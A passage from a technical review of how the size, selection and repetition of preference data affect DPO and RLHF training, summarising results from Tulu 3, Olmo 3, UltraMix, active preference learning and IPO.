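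The last column seems to conflict with the large gain Bernardelle and Demartini got from pooling their data. A mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs left the instruction-tuned model more toxic than it started. Training length was the same, so the model saw fewer pairs for each goal, but that alone would explain a smaller improvement, not a decline. The researchers suspect that similar prompts came with conflicting answers. In the helpfulness set, the preferred answer to a dangerous request may be unsafe. The effect of pooling therefore depends on whether the datasets reward the same general quality or have different goals, not just on the total number of pairs.

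### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

A developer can enlarge a dataset by writing new prompts or by making more pairs for the prompts it already has. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested both. When the team added pairs with new prompts, scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks.

To test the other route, the team built three versions of UltraFeedback, with about 64,000 pairs (one per prompt), 180,000 pairs and 383,000 pairs (nearly every possible pair). The model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well on average as the one trained on 64,000, but scored slightly lower in reading comprehension, school mathematics and open-ended chat.

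One possible reason is that the extra pairs only recombine the same four answers. But new answers to the same prompts may not be enough either. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, reports that sampling more answers to existing prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are, did not clearly improve DPO. It concludes that unique and varied prompts work better.

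The same pattern appears at a tiny scale in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), in which a small model learned to write sonnets. With 65 pairs on prompts that the model had not seen in supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised its score for textual overlap with the real poems by 0.28, from about 41.5, a gain so small that it could be due to chance. With 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts, DPO brought no gain.

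New prompts do not always help, though. In the experiments for *Tulu 3*, adding previously unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, to one of the best mixtures lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.27 to 61.55. Synthetic pairs for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted. The team kept the data that improved results and ended up with 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's mixture did include the unused WildChat prompts.

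These final mixtures beat UltraFeedback alone by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 points for the larger one. The team attributes the difference to UltraFeedback's answers, most of which come from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model they were tuning. If that is right, a dataset large enough for one model can be too easy for a stronger one.

### Where the gains stop on newer models

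Comparable curves for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The clearest is in *Olmo 3* (2025), a later report from Ai2. Ai2 made many of its preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, then trained on increasing numbers of these pairs.

Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, adding more pairs either had no effect or lowered the scores. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the score had not levelled off when the other two began to fall. The best number of pairs therefore depended on the task, even with the same starting model and kind of data.

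The decline may come from longer training rather than bad pairs, because the Olmo models went through their data once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. The team regards the peak as a sign of too much optimisation and cites theoretical work that supports stopping early. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies the number of distinct pairs while keeping the number of steps fixed.

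The way the pairs were made may explain why the earlier Tülu models could use nearly three times as many. If the chosen answer always comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family, every pair shows much the same difference, and the model being trained may learn it early. It may also learn to be wordy. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the rejected one, and the team had to limit this difference in its chat data to prevent wordiness. Neither report directly tested whether the way the pairs were made affects how many a model can use, so this explanation is a guess.

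Reasoning models can gain from far smaller sets. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of mathematical solutions. In one experiment, they used 3,500 problems and varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solutions and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Tuning on a carefully selected 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs worked about as well as tuning on all of them. The model was already good at mathematics, so there was little room for more pairs to show a benefit.

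### When a little preference data makes a model worse

Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, found that a small preference dataset can make a model worse, although their model has only 1 million parameters and generates traffic instead of text. Given one second of movement in a street scene, it predicts the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, pedestrians and other road users. Like a language model, it generates its output one step at a time, and the training loss is close to DPO's.

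Tian and Goel built the preference pairs without human labelling. For each scene in the original training data, the model generated 64 possible futures, and an automatic measure ranked them by how closely they matched what actually happened, using features such as collisions, distance from the edge of the road and speed. Tian and Goel treated the 16 closest as preferred and the 16 furthest as rejected, which gave 16 comparisons per scene. With the full dataset, the model's realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739.

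Tuning on few comparisons made the model less realistic. As the number of comparisons grew, tuning began to improve realism instead. With only half as many comparisons as scenes, realism fell as the model's KL divergence from the reference model increased. With more comparisons, the model was more realistic at the same divergence, though too much divergence still reduced realism.

Tian and Goel attribute the harm to over-optimisation: the model fits too closely to a few comparisons, which give an incomplete picture of what is preferred. But the harm could also come from repetition. They report 200,000 fine-tuning steps for all experiments, and if that includes this one, the model went through the smaller datasets many more times than the larger ones. Under both explanations, the risk comes from training for a long time on few comparisons, so a developer with a small dataset can still reduce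 it by training for fewer steps.

More comparisons on the same scenes helped here, unlike in the UltraFeedback experiment. The two cases differ in that each additional comparison here could add two new futures, all of which came from the model being trained. The ranking was also automatic and consistent, whereas a language model's ratings of four text answers are noisy. This result from a million-parameter traffic model is weak evidence about chatbots, but it does show that using more pairs per prompt can help in some settings.

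### The range of useful dataset sizes

DPO can work well with relatively few pairs when people label the model's own answers. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning wrote several answers to each request, and people judged the two that differed most. After DPO on about 11,000 such pairs, the model beat its starting point by 64 to 36 in a side-by-side comparison. By Bernardelle and Demartini's measure, this is a gain of 28 points, more than their best result with six times as many pairs. The two studies used different test questions and judges, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

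The following table gives the sizes at which researchers saw gains or failed to see them:

| Goal | Starting model | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets | Small model, fine-tuned on sonnets | 65 to 325 | Little or no gain |
| Mathematics | Nemotron-8B | 1,000 (selected) to 16,500 | Gains of up to about 2 points from the first 1,000 |
| Harmlessness | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Up to 11,200 | Clear gain |
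| Harmlessness | Mistral-7B base | Up to 11,200 | More toxic |
| General chat | 7B model after supervised fine-tuning | About 11,000, on-policy | Wins 64 to 36 |
| General chat | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 6,048 to 67,248 | Peak gains of 7.5 to 19.1 points |
| Chat and logic puzzles | Olmo 3 Instruct | 75,000 to 100,000 | Best results |
| Competition mathematics | Olmo 3 Instruct | Beyond the peak for chat | No levelling off at that point |
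| Broad range of skills | Tülu 3, 8B and 70B | 271,409 and 334,302 | Final mixtures |

A few thousand to about ten thousand preference pairs have often been enough to visibly improve an instruction-tuned model on one fairly narrow goal. Developers who wanted better results across many skills have used roughly 70,000 to 330,000. These sizes worked, but in most cases nobody checked whether half as many pairs would have worked just as well.

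No single number could replace the table, because some pairs add more information than others. A sixth pair on an old prompt may add nothing, while a pair on a new kind of prompt may add a skill that the rest of the data lacks. How developers make the pairs also matters. *AIR* (2025) reports an average improvement of 5.3 points over ordinary DPO data with the size held at 14,000 pairs. The best size also depends on the learning rate, because a bigger dataset normally means longer training. The developers of *Olmo 3* trained with several dataset sizes and learning rates, then picked the best candidates using their development tests and their own reading of the models' answers.

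## Can better-chosen data replace more data?

Careful selection can save training time or labels, depending on when it happens. Selecting from pairs that already have labels saves only the time it would take to train on the rest. If developers select pairs before anyone labels them, they can avoid labeling the others. Selection also takes computation, because a model has to score, and often write, answers that then go unused.

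### Selecting pairs the model can still learn from

A developer with a labelled pool can rank its pairs by their reward margins. The explicit margin is the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two answers, while the implicit margin comes from the language model being tuned. Earlier researchers had found that it helps to select pairs with a large explicit margin, and also that it helps to select pairs with a small implicit one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, showed that these two rules can contradict each other on the same pair, and combined them into a score called alignment potential:

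$$M_{AP} = |m_{\mathrm{explicit}}| - |m_{\mathrm{implicit}}|$$

Each margin $m$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The explicit rewards come from the reward model, and the implicit rewards come from the language model. The score is based on the algebra behind DPO, in which a perfectly tuned model's implicit margin equals the true reward margin. The gap between the two margins therefore measures how much the model can still learn from a pair. The score is high when the two answers' explicit rewards differ clearly but their implicit rewards do not yet.

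The absolute values reduce the effect of wrong labels. In one example, the reward model rated a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model rated the right one 5.5 higher. Without the absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But they also exclude correctly labelled pairs that the language model gets confidently wrong, which could be the most useful ones in a clean dataset.

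DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training, so Huang and colleagues used the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. This reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. β also sets the balance between the two margins in the score and needs tuning.

They also prove that, in an idealised case, training on the pair of answers whose errors differ most takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. An answer's error is the difference between its implicit reward and its true reward. Only differences between rewards matter, so training is complete when all n possible answers to a prompt have equal errors, and the variance V of the errors measures how far the model is from that point. A step of the best size on one pair makes its two errors equal, which lowers V by their squared difference divided by 2n.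 For a random pair, the squared difference averages 2V, so a step removes 1/n of V on average. For the pair with the highest and lowest errors, the squared difference is at least 4V, so a step removes at least 2/n of V.

The proof assumes that the developer knows the true rewards and picks a new pair before every step. It also uses the gap without the protection against wrong labels. In the experiments, the team used an imperfect reward model to score the pool before training, so the proof only explains why the approach might work.

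To test selection alone, the team took a version of UltraFeedback with newly sampled answers and used SimPO to tune Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B chat models on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.5 and 6.2 points respectively, and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1 points. This comparison doesn't show whether training on the selected pairs works as well as training on the whole set.

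In a larger experiment, Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat Gemma trained on a full dataset of about 60,000 pairs, built from all the UltraFeedback prompts, by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. However, the 30,000 were not a subset of the 60,000. The team started with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had a language model rewrite them into new ones, generated answers, and selected pairs from the combined pool. If each prompt gave one pair, as in their other experiments, at least 10,000 of the selected pairs came from rewritten prompts. The gain could therefore come from the rewritten prompts as well as from the selection.

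A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much selected new pairs add over ordinary ones. The team trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and then on 20,000, with different sources for the second half. The Arena-Hard scores were:

| Second 10,000 pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 24.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| More UltraFeedback prompts, unselected | 35.0 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
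| Rewritten prompts, selected by explicit margin | 31.4 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Rewritten prompts, selected by alignment potential | 35.4 | 34.6 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

With DPO, training on pairs selected by alignment potential scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than training on ordinary pairs, while doubling the data had added more than 10 points. With SimPO, the selected pairs gave a gain of 6 to 7 points. The result for 30,000 pairs also used SimPO, so a developer who uses DPO should not expect the same reduction in data.

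The figure of 30,000 counts only the pairs used in training, but the team also had to generate and score the pairs it rejected. Even when the pool already exists, scoring it offsets part of the compute saved by training on fewer pairs. By the usual rule of thumb, the backward pass in training takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so running the model once over 60,000 pairs to score them takes about as much compute as training on 20,000. Selecting half of such a pool would save the training on 30,000 pairs, so the net saving would be about a sixth of the compute needed to train on the whole pool. If the reward model has not already scored the answers, scoring them takes additional compute.

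### Filtering a mixture of datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied selection to five public preference datasets at once. The largest was TuluDPO, the mixture of about 270,000 pairs released with Tülu 3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt by task type, difficulty and quality, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored both answers. In four of the five datasets, the answer marked as preferred scored higher in only 70% to 80% of the pairs.

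Their first filter kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen answer that scored well and beat the rejected one. This left 170,000 pairs, and models trained on them fell behind TuluDPO on coding and on following instructions. The team found that the filter had removed too many requests for information and reasoning problems. They added 17,000 pairs for mathematics and coding, then 3,000 for information and reasoning with slightly weaker prompts. The result, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs. The average scores on 14 benchmarks were:

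| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO, about 270,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
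| UltraMix, final version, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on all eight models tested. For Llama, the strict filter accounts for only 0.2 points of the improvement, and the other 1.9 came from putting pairs back. Quality filters can remove whole kinds of task, which the team noticed only because they checked the benchmarks one by one. They then adjusted the mixture based on those scores, so the same benchmarks probably overstate the gain a little. UltraMix also contains pairs from four datasets that are not in TuluDPO, so the comparison tests mixing as well as selection.

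A smaller experiment on a single dataset, HelpSteer3, isolates the effect of removing pairs. When Djuhera and colleagues dropped the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the marked choice, the average rose by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. When they kept only pairs with a large reward gap, the average fell by 1.08 and 0.67. This drop is consistent with the finding that pairs with a large margin beat random ones, because the baseline here was the full dataset, and selected pairs can be better than average without making up for the ones removed.

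The 30% saving is in training. To find the 190,000 pairs, the team had to run the 70-billion-parameter judge and the reward model over all five datasets, which may have taken more compute than is saved by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 80,000 fewer pairs. But they released the annotations, so anyone who trains on UltraMix gets the benefit without having to repeat the scoring.

### The quality of the chosen answer

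Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which half of a pair deserves the effort. They start from a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen answers in the data and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected ones, and assume that the two answers to a prompt are drawn independently. Then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

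Tuning makes an answer more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the tuned model learns to write answers like the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. At the usual β of about 0.1 the limit is looser, because the ratio is raised to the tenth power, which pushes the model beyond a typical chosen answer. The formula also gives the two distributions equal weight, so the evidence that chosen answers matter more comes mainly from the experiments.

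For these, the team collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval before DPO, on different combinations:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
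| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

With UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. Widening the gap between the two answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical, but improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant.

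This may explain why selecting by explicit margin often works, because a pair with a wide margin tends to have a good chosen answer. It may also explain part of alignment potential's success. Huang and colleagues compared their score with each margin separately and with random selection, but not with taking the pairs whose chosen answers scored highest.

Rejected answers still improve some scores. When the team dropped them and trained the model only to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers, it scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, close to DPO's 36.5. But it scored 3.3 points lower than the DPO model on following instructions and 5.1 points lower on truthfulness.

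The table also shows that better answers did not make up for a smaller dataset. The worst combination from UltraFeedback scored 25.8, higher than the best from Open Assistant 2, which has a ninth as many prompts. This is only a rough comparison because the datasets' prompts and answers also differ. Getting better answers also takes more work, since a developer who keeps the best and worst of five has to generate and score all five for each prompt, then discard three.

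### Choosing which pairs to label

All these methods need a score or label for every pair before they can select any. Active preference learning avoids this by choosing which pairs to send to the labeller. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier active methods, tested on narrower sets of prompts, reached a given quality with a half to a fifth of the labels otherwise needed. The paper's own method, developed at Google DeepMind, needed less than a tenth.

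The comparison was with offline RLHF, in which the starting model writes all the answers for labelling before any training begins. The new algorithm updates both models after every 64 labels:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model predicts which answer in each possible pair a labeller would prefer. It has an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of its main network, each with different random starting weights, so it gives 100 predictions per pair. The algorithm picks the pair on which they vary most.
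3. The labeller chooses the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs, and the reward model trains on the results.
4. The language model trains on the reward model's predictions for these answers, and for 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts that need no labels.

One prompt asked whether a text about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The predictions varied most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label shows which answer is right, and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would add almost no information.

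Online training of this kind tends to improve for a while and then collapse. In step 4, the training signal for an answer is p − ½, where p is its predicted chance of beating the other answer. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, for example, an answer with a 90% chance of winning would get +0.45 instead of +0.40, and the other answer would get −0.35 instead of −0.40.

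A simulator, rather than people, labelled these pairs. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it drew each choice at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same simulator measured the results by comparing the tuned model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of the starting model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. On this measure, fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Human labellers disagree in less regular ways than the simulator's random choices, and any quirk of the simulator that the language model learned to exploit would have counted as an improvement.

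The paper also claims a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. Extending the curves, they predict that their algorithm with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the first number lies 5 times beyond their data and the second 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If either levels off below that, the predicted gain no longer holds.

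The team measures its saving in labels, not computation. By a rough count from their description, the new algorithm generates 32 answers per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. The offline method generates four per label, two for labelling and two for tuning the language model, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. So the new algorithm doesn't seem to need more generated text to reach the same quality, although it generates eight times as much per label.

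With human labellers, this method would also be slow, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds and training would have to wait for the labellers in each one. The team also tried retraining both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels. This also did much better than the offline method, and it would fit more easily with the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes.

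### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the current model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. They compared labelling random pairs with first picking the prompts where the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. Both methods had the same labelling budget and number of training steps.

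They tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using reward models or GPT-5 models as judges. Harmlessness results for three small models, averaged over three runs, include the following. Win rates are against the model before DPO, and the last two columns give the change in average accuracy on general benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
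|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.20 | −0.78 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
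| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |

Active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model for harmlessness. With GPT-5-mini, random selection won every time. Active selection did much better only where some runs with random pairs had collapsed. In the two bottom rows, the random runs varied so widely that one collapsed run out of three could account for most of the damage. In their results section, Oh and colleagues describe protection against such collapses as the clearest benefit of active selection, but in their abstract they say that active selection does not limit the damage significantly better than random selection. Three runs are too few to tell whether it does.

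The collapses also show that a high win rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, the language model's answers got shorter and shorter. After 500 steps it returned an empty answer to all 16 test prompts, but its win rate was above 70%.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline RLHF, so that figure includes the effects of new answers from an improving model, the constant that prevents collapse, and the choice of pairs. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, both versions already had new answers from the current model. The researchers suggest that these answers are informative enough for a random pair to work well. Online training could therefore account for most of the saving, with active selection adding little.

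The closest match between the two studies is Asghari and colleagues' own online method with random pairs. Their selection method did better than this too, but they show the difference only as curves on a graph and don't put a number on it. Three differences in design could explain why selection helped them and not the other team:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Online RLHF with a reward model | Online DPO |
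| Selected pair | The one on which 100 predictions disagree most | The one with the largest implicit margin |
| Scale | 9 billion parameters, up to 200,000 labels | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, datasets of 10,000 examples |

The selection rule is probably the most important of these. A large implicit margin means the model strongly prefers one answer. If the model is right, the label only confirms what it already predicts. Alignment potential counts a large implicit margin against a pair, and Asghari and colleagues look for pairs where the model is uncertain. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result is evidence against that rule more than against active selection in general. The reward model may also matter, since Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results from online training without one. A direct test would use their selection rule in online DPO, with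 random pairs as the baseline.

Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of generating answers, selecting pairs and training took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as without it (9 seconds). The extra time is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels almost for free, but it could be worthwhile with human labellers. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, selection adds less than 3 seconds of computing per label, which costs far less than paying a person to read two answers. This selection rule saved no labels, but one that reliably saved even a small share of human labels would pay for itself.

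## What happens when a model is trained on the same preference data several times?

A second pass over the same preference pairs usually lowers the training loss, but it can make the model worse at ranking pairs outside the training set. In the clearest recent test, going from one pass to two lowered DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs by nearly three points. The quality of the model's answers is less predictable. It sometimes improves with a second pass, but in other experiments it began to fall before the first pass ended.

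### One label looks like certainty

Most preference datasets record only one label for each pair of answers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed why this makes DPO prone to overfitting. Suppose that 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. With a single label, one answer wins 100% of the time in the data. Collecting a few more labels may still miss the disagreement, since three people would all pick the same answer 52% of the time, and ten people 11% of the time.

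Under Bradley–Terry, a preference of 100% requires an infinite gap between the two scores. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and a model that minimised it completely would give the losing answer a probability of zero. A larger β doesn't prevent this, because an infinite gap needs an infinite change in the log-ratio at every β. The reference model therefore restrains the trained model less as the labels look more certain.

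The cause lies in what RLHF and DPO maximise. When Bradley–Terry holds, both amount to maximising the average of

$$\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

minus the KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to another one. This function has no upper limit. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

In practice, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. Margins also grow more slowly as they get larger, because each use of a pair raises its margin roughly in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and no other pair affects the margin, it is 0.5 after one use, 2.3 after ten, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000.

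Under the same formula, every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. Once a correctly labelled pair has reached a margin of 3, its weight is only 0.05, while a mislabelled pair still at −1 has a weight of 0.73. Later passes therefore give the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on toy examples. One had no prompt, three possible answers (A, B and C), and three comparisons in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. Each of the 18,000 training steps used nine randomly drawn comparisons, so training used each comparison about 54,000 times. DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried.

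RLHF may overfit less than DPO because its reward model never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit the labels perfectly, partly because developers regularise it. With finite rewards, the KL penalty can still keep the trained model close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The toy example can't show how serious this is for a language model, because it let each answer's probability change freely. In a neural network, all the pairs share the same parameters, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how much one another's margins grow. Nothing in the loss itself stops the growth, but only experiments can show how many passes over the data it takes to do harm.

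### A finite target for the margin

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is to maximise $p$ itself instead of $\Psi(p)$. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the KL penalty keeps its force even when the labels look certain. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the trained model's log-ratio minus the reference model's. (The original paper writes τ for β.) The target comes from using each pair in both orders. With the chosen answer first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and with the rejected answer first it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between them, at $1/(2\beta)$. Unlike DPO, IPO penalises a pair for overshooting.

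Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer 100% at every β. IPO's optimum gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. More passes over the data bring a model trained with IPO closer to the optimum for its β, but going past that optimum would increase the loss.

A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target for every pair, whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on pairs whose answers are almost equally good and weakens it on pairs with an obvious winner.

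IPO's target also measures change from the reference model, so a pair can meet it while the trained model still ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. At β = 0.1, the target is a gain of 5 in the log-ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. If the reference model's log-ratio is −12, IPO's optimum is −7, where the loss on that pair is zero but the rejected answer is still about 1,100 times as likely as the chosen one. As an alternative, the paper mentions a separate margin for each pair, based on the reference model's log-ratio.

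### How the chosen answer can become less likely

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO both control the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not the individual probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer 12%, the rejected answer 8% and all other answers 80%. If training changes the first two to 6% and 0.5%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 12 and the DPO loss falls. But the chosen answer is half as likely as before, and the other answers have gained 13.5 percentage points although no one judged them.

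An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows that IPO's finite target also allows probability to move to answers that aren't in the data. They consider three answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and a dataset that compares only the first two. Infinitely many models then minimise the loss. If people always prefer the first answer and β is 1, a model that gives the three answers 40%, 24% and 36% has the same loss as one that gives them 4%, 2.4% and 93.6%. The second model puts nearly all the probability on the answer missing from the dataset.

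A falling probability isn't always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why some decline is normal. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble what it writes itself. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

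$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can only stay at zero or fall. Any movement away from the reference model lowers it, whether the answers get better or worse. Other models wrote the answers in a dataset such as UltraFeedback, so the approximation is weaker there if the reference model hasn't trained on those answers.

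Rafailov and colleagues then compared win rates with the size of the decline on held-out chosen answers. As the decline grew, win rates rose and then fell. The decline is therefore a rough measure of how far the model has moved, but developers can't use it to determine where to stop.

### The early evidence from reward models

Researchers first saw problems with repeated preference data in reward models. The InstructGPT team's reward model overfit within a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons together. Held-out loss can also get worse after one epoch, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) investigated why in *Iterative Data Smoothing*.

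They attribute the problem to uneven coverage. In their main example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap between the first two scores. The single comparison favours the first answer 73% of the time and the third 27% of the time. Either way, the loss is lowest when the estimated gap between those two scores is infinite. If the comparison favours the third answer, a language model tuned on the scores would choose that answer, even though its true score is 0, so one misleading label causes both overfitting and over-optimisation.

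This also gives a plausible reason for stopping after one pass. The gap for the well-covered comparison has a finite optimum, which training soon reaches. The gap for the rare comparison grows with every pass, so later passes mainly fit that comparison. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for any dataset size above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which fully minimising the training loss has at least a 9% chance of making the expected loss arbitrarily large.

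Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, replaces the hard labels after each pass with softer ones that take the model's predictions into account. If the data contain many comparisons of two answers, the model's prediction soon approaches the true preference, and the labels converge to it. If they contain only one comparison, the model's prediction has moved little from 50%, so the label softens and has less influence on the next pass. They report that the method works better than ordinary training on toy problems and with neural networks.

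The method reduces the influence of rare comparisons whether their labels are right or wrong. In most language-model datasets, each exact pair occurs only once, so "rare" has to mean unlike the other pairs. A correct label on an unusual prompt may lose influence along with incorrect ones. The proofs do not cover this case because their toy problems have no similarity between answers.

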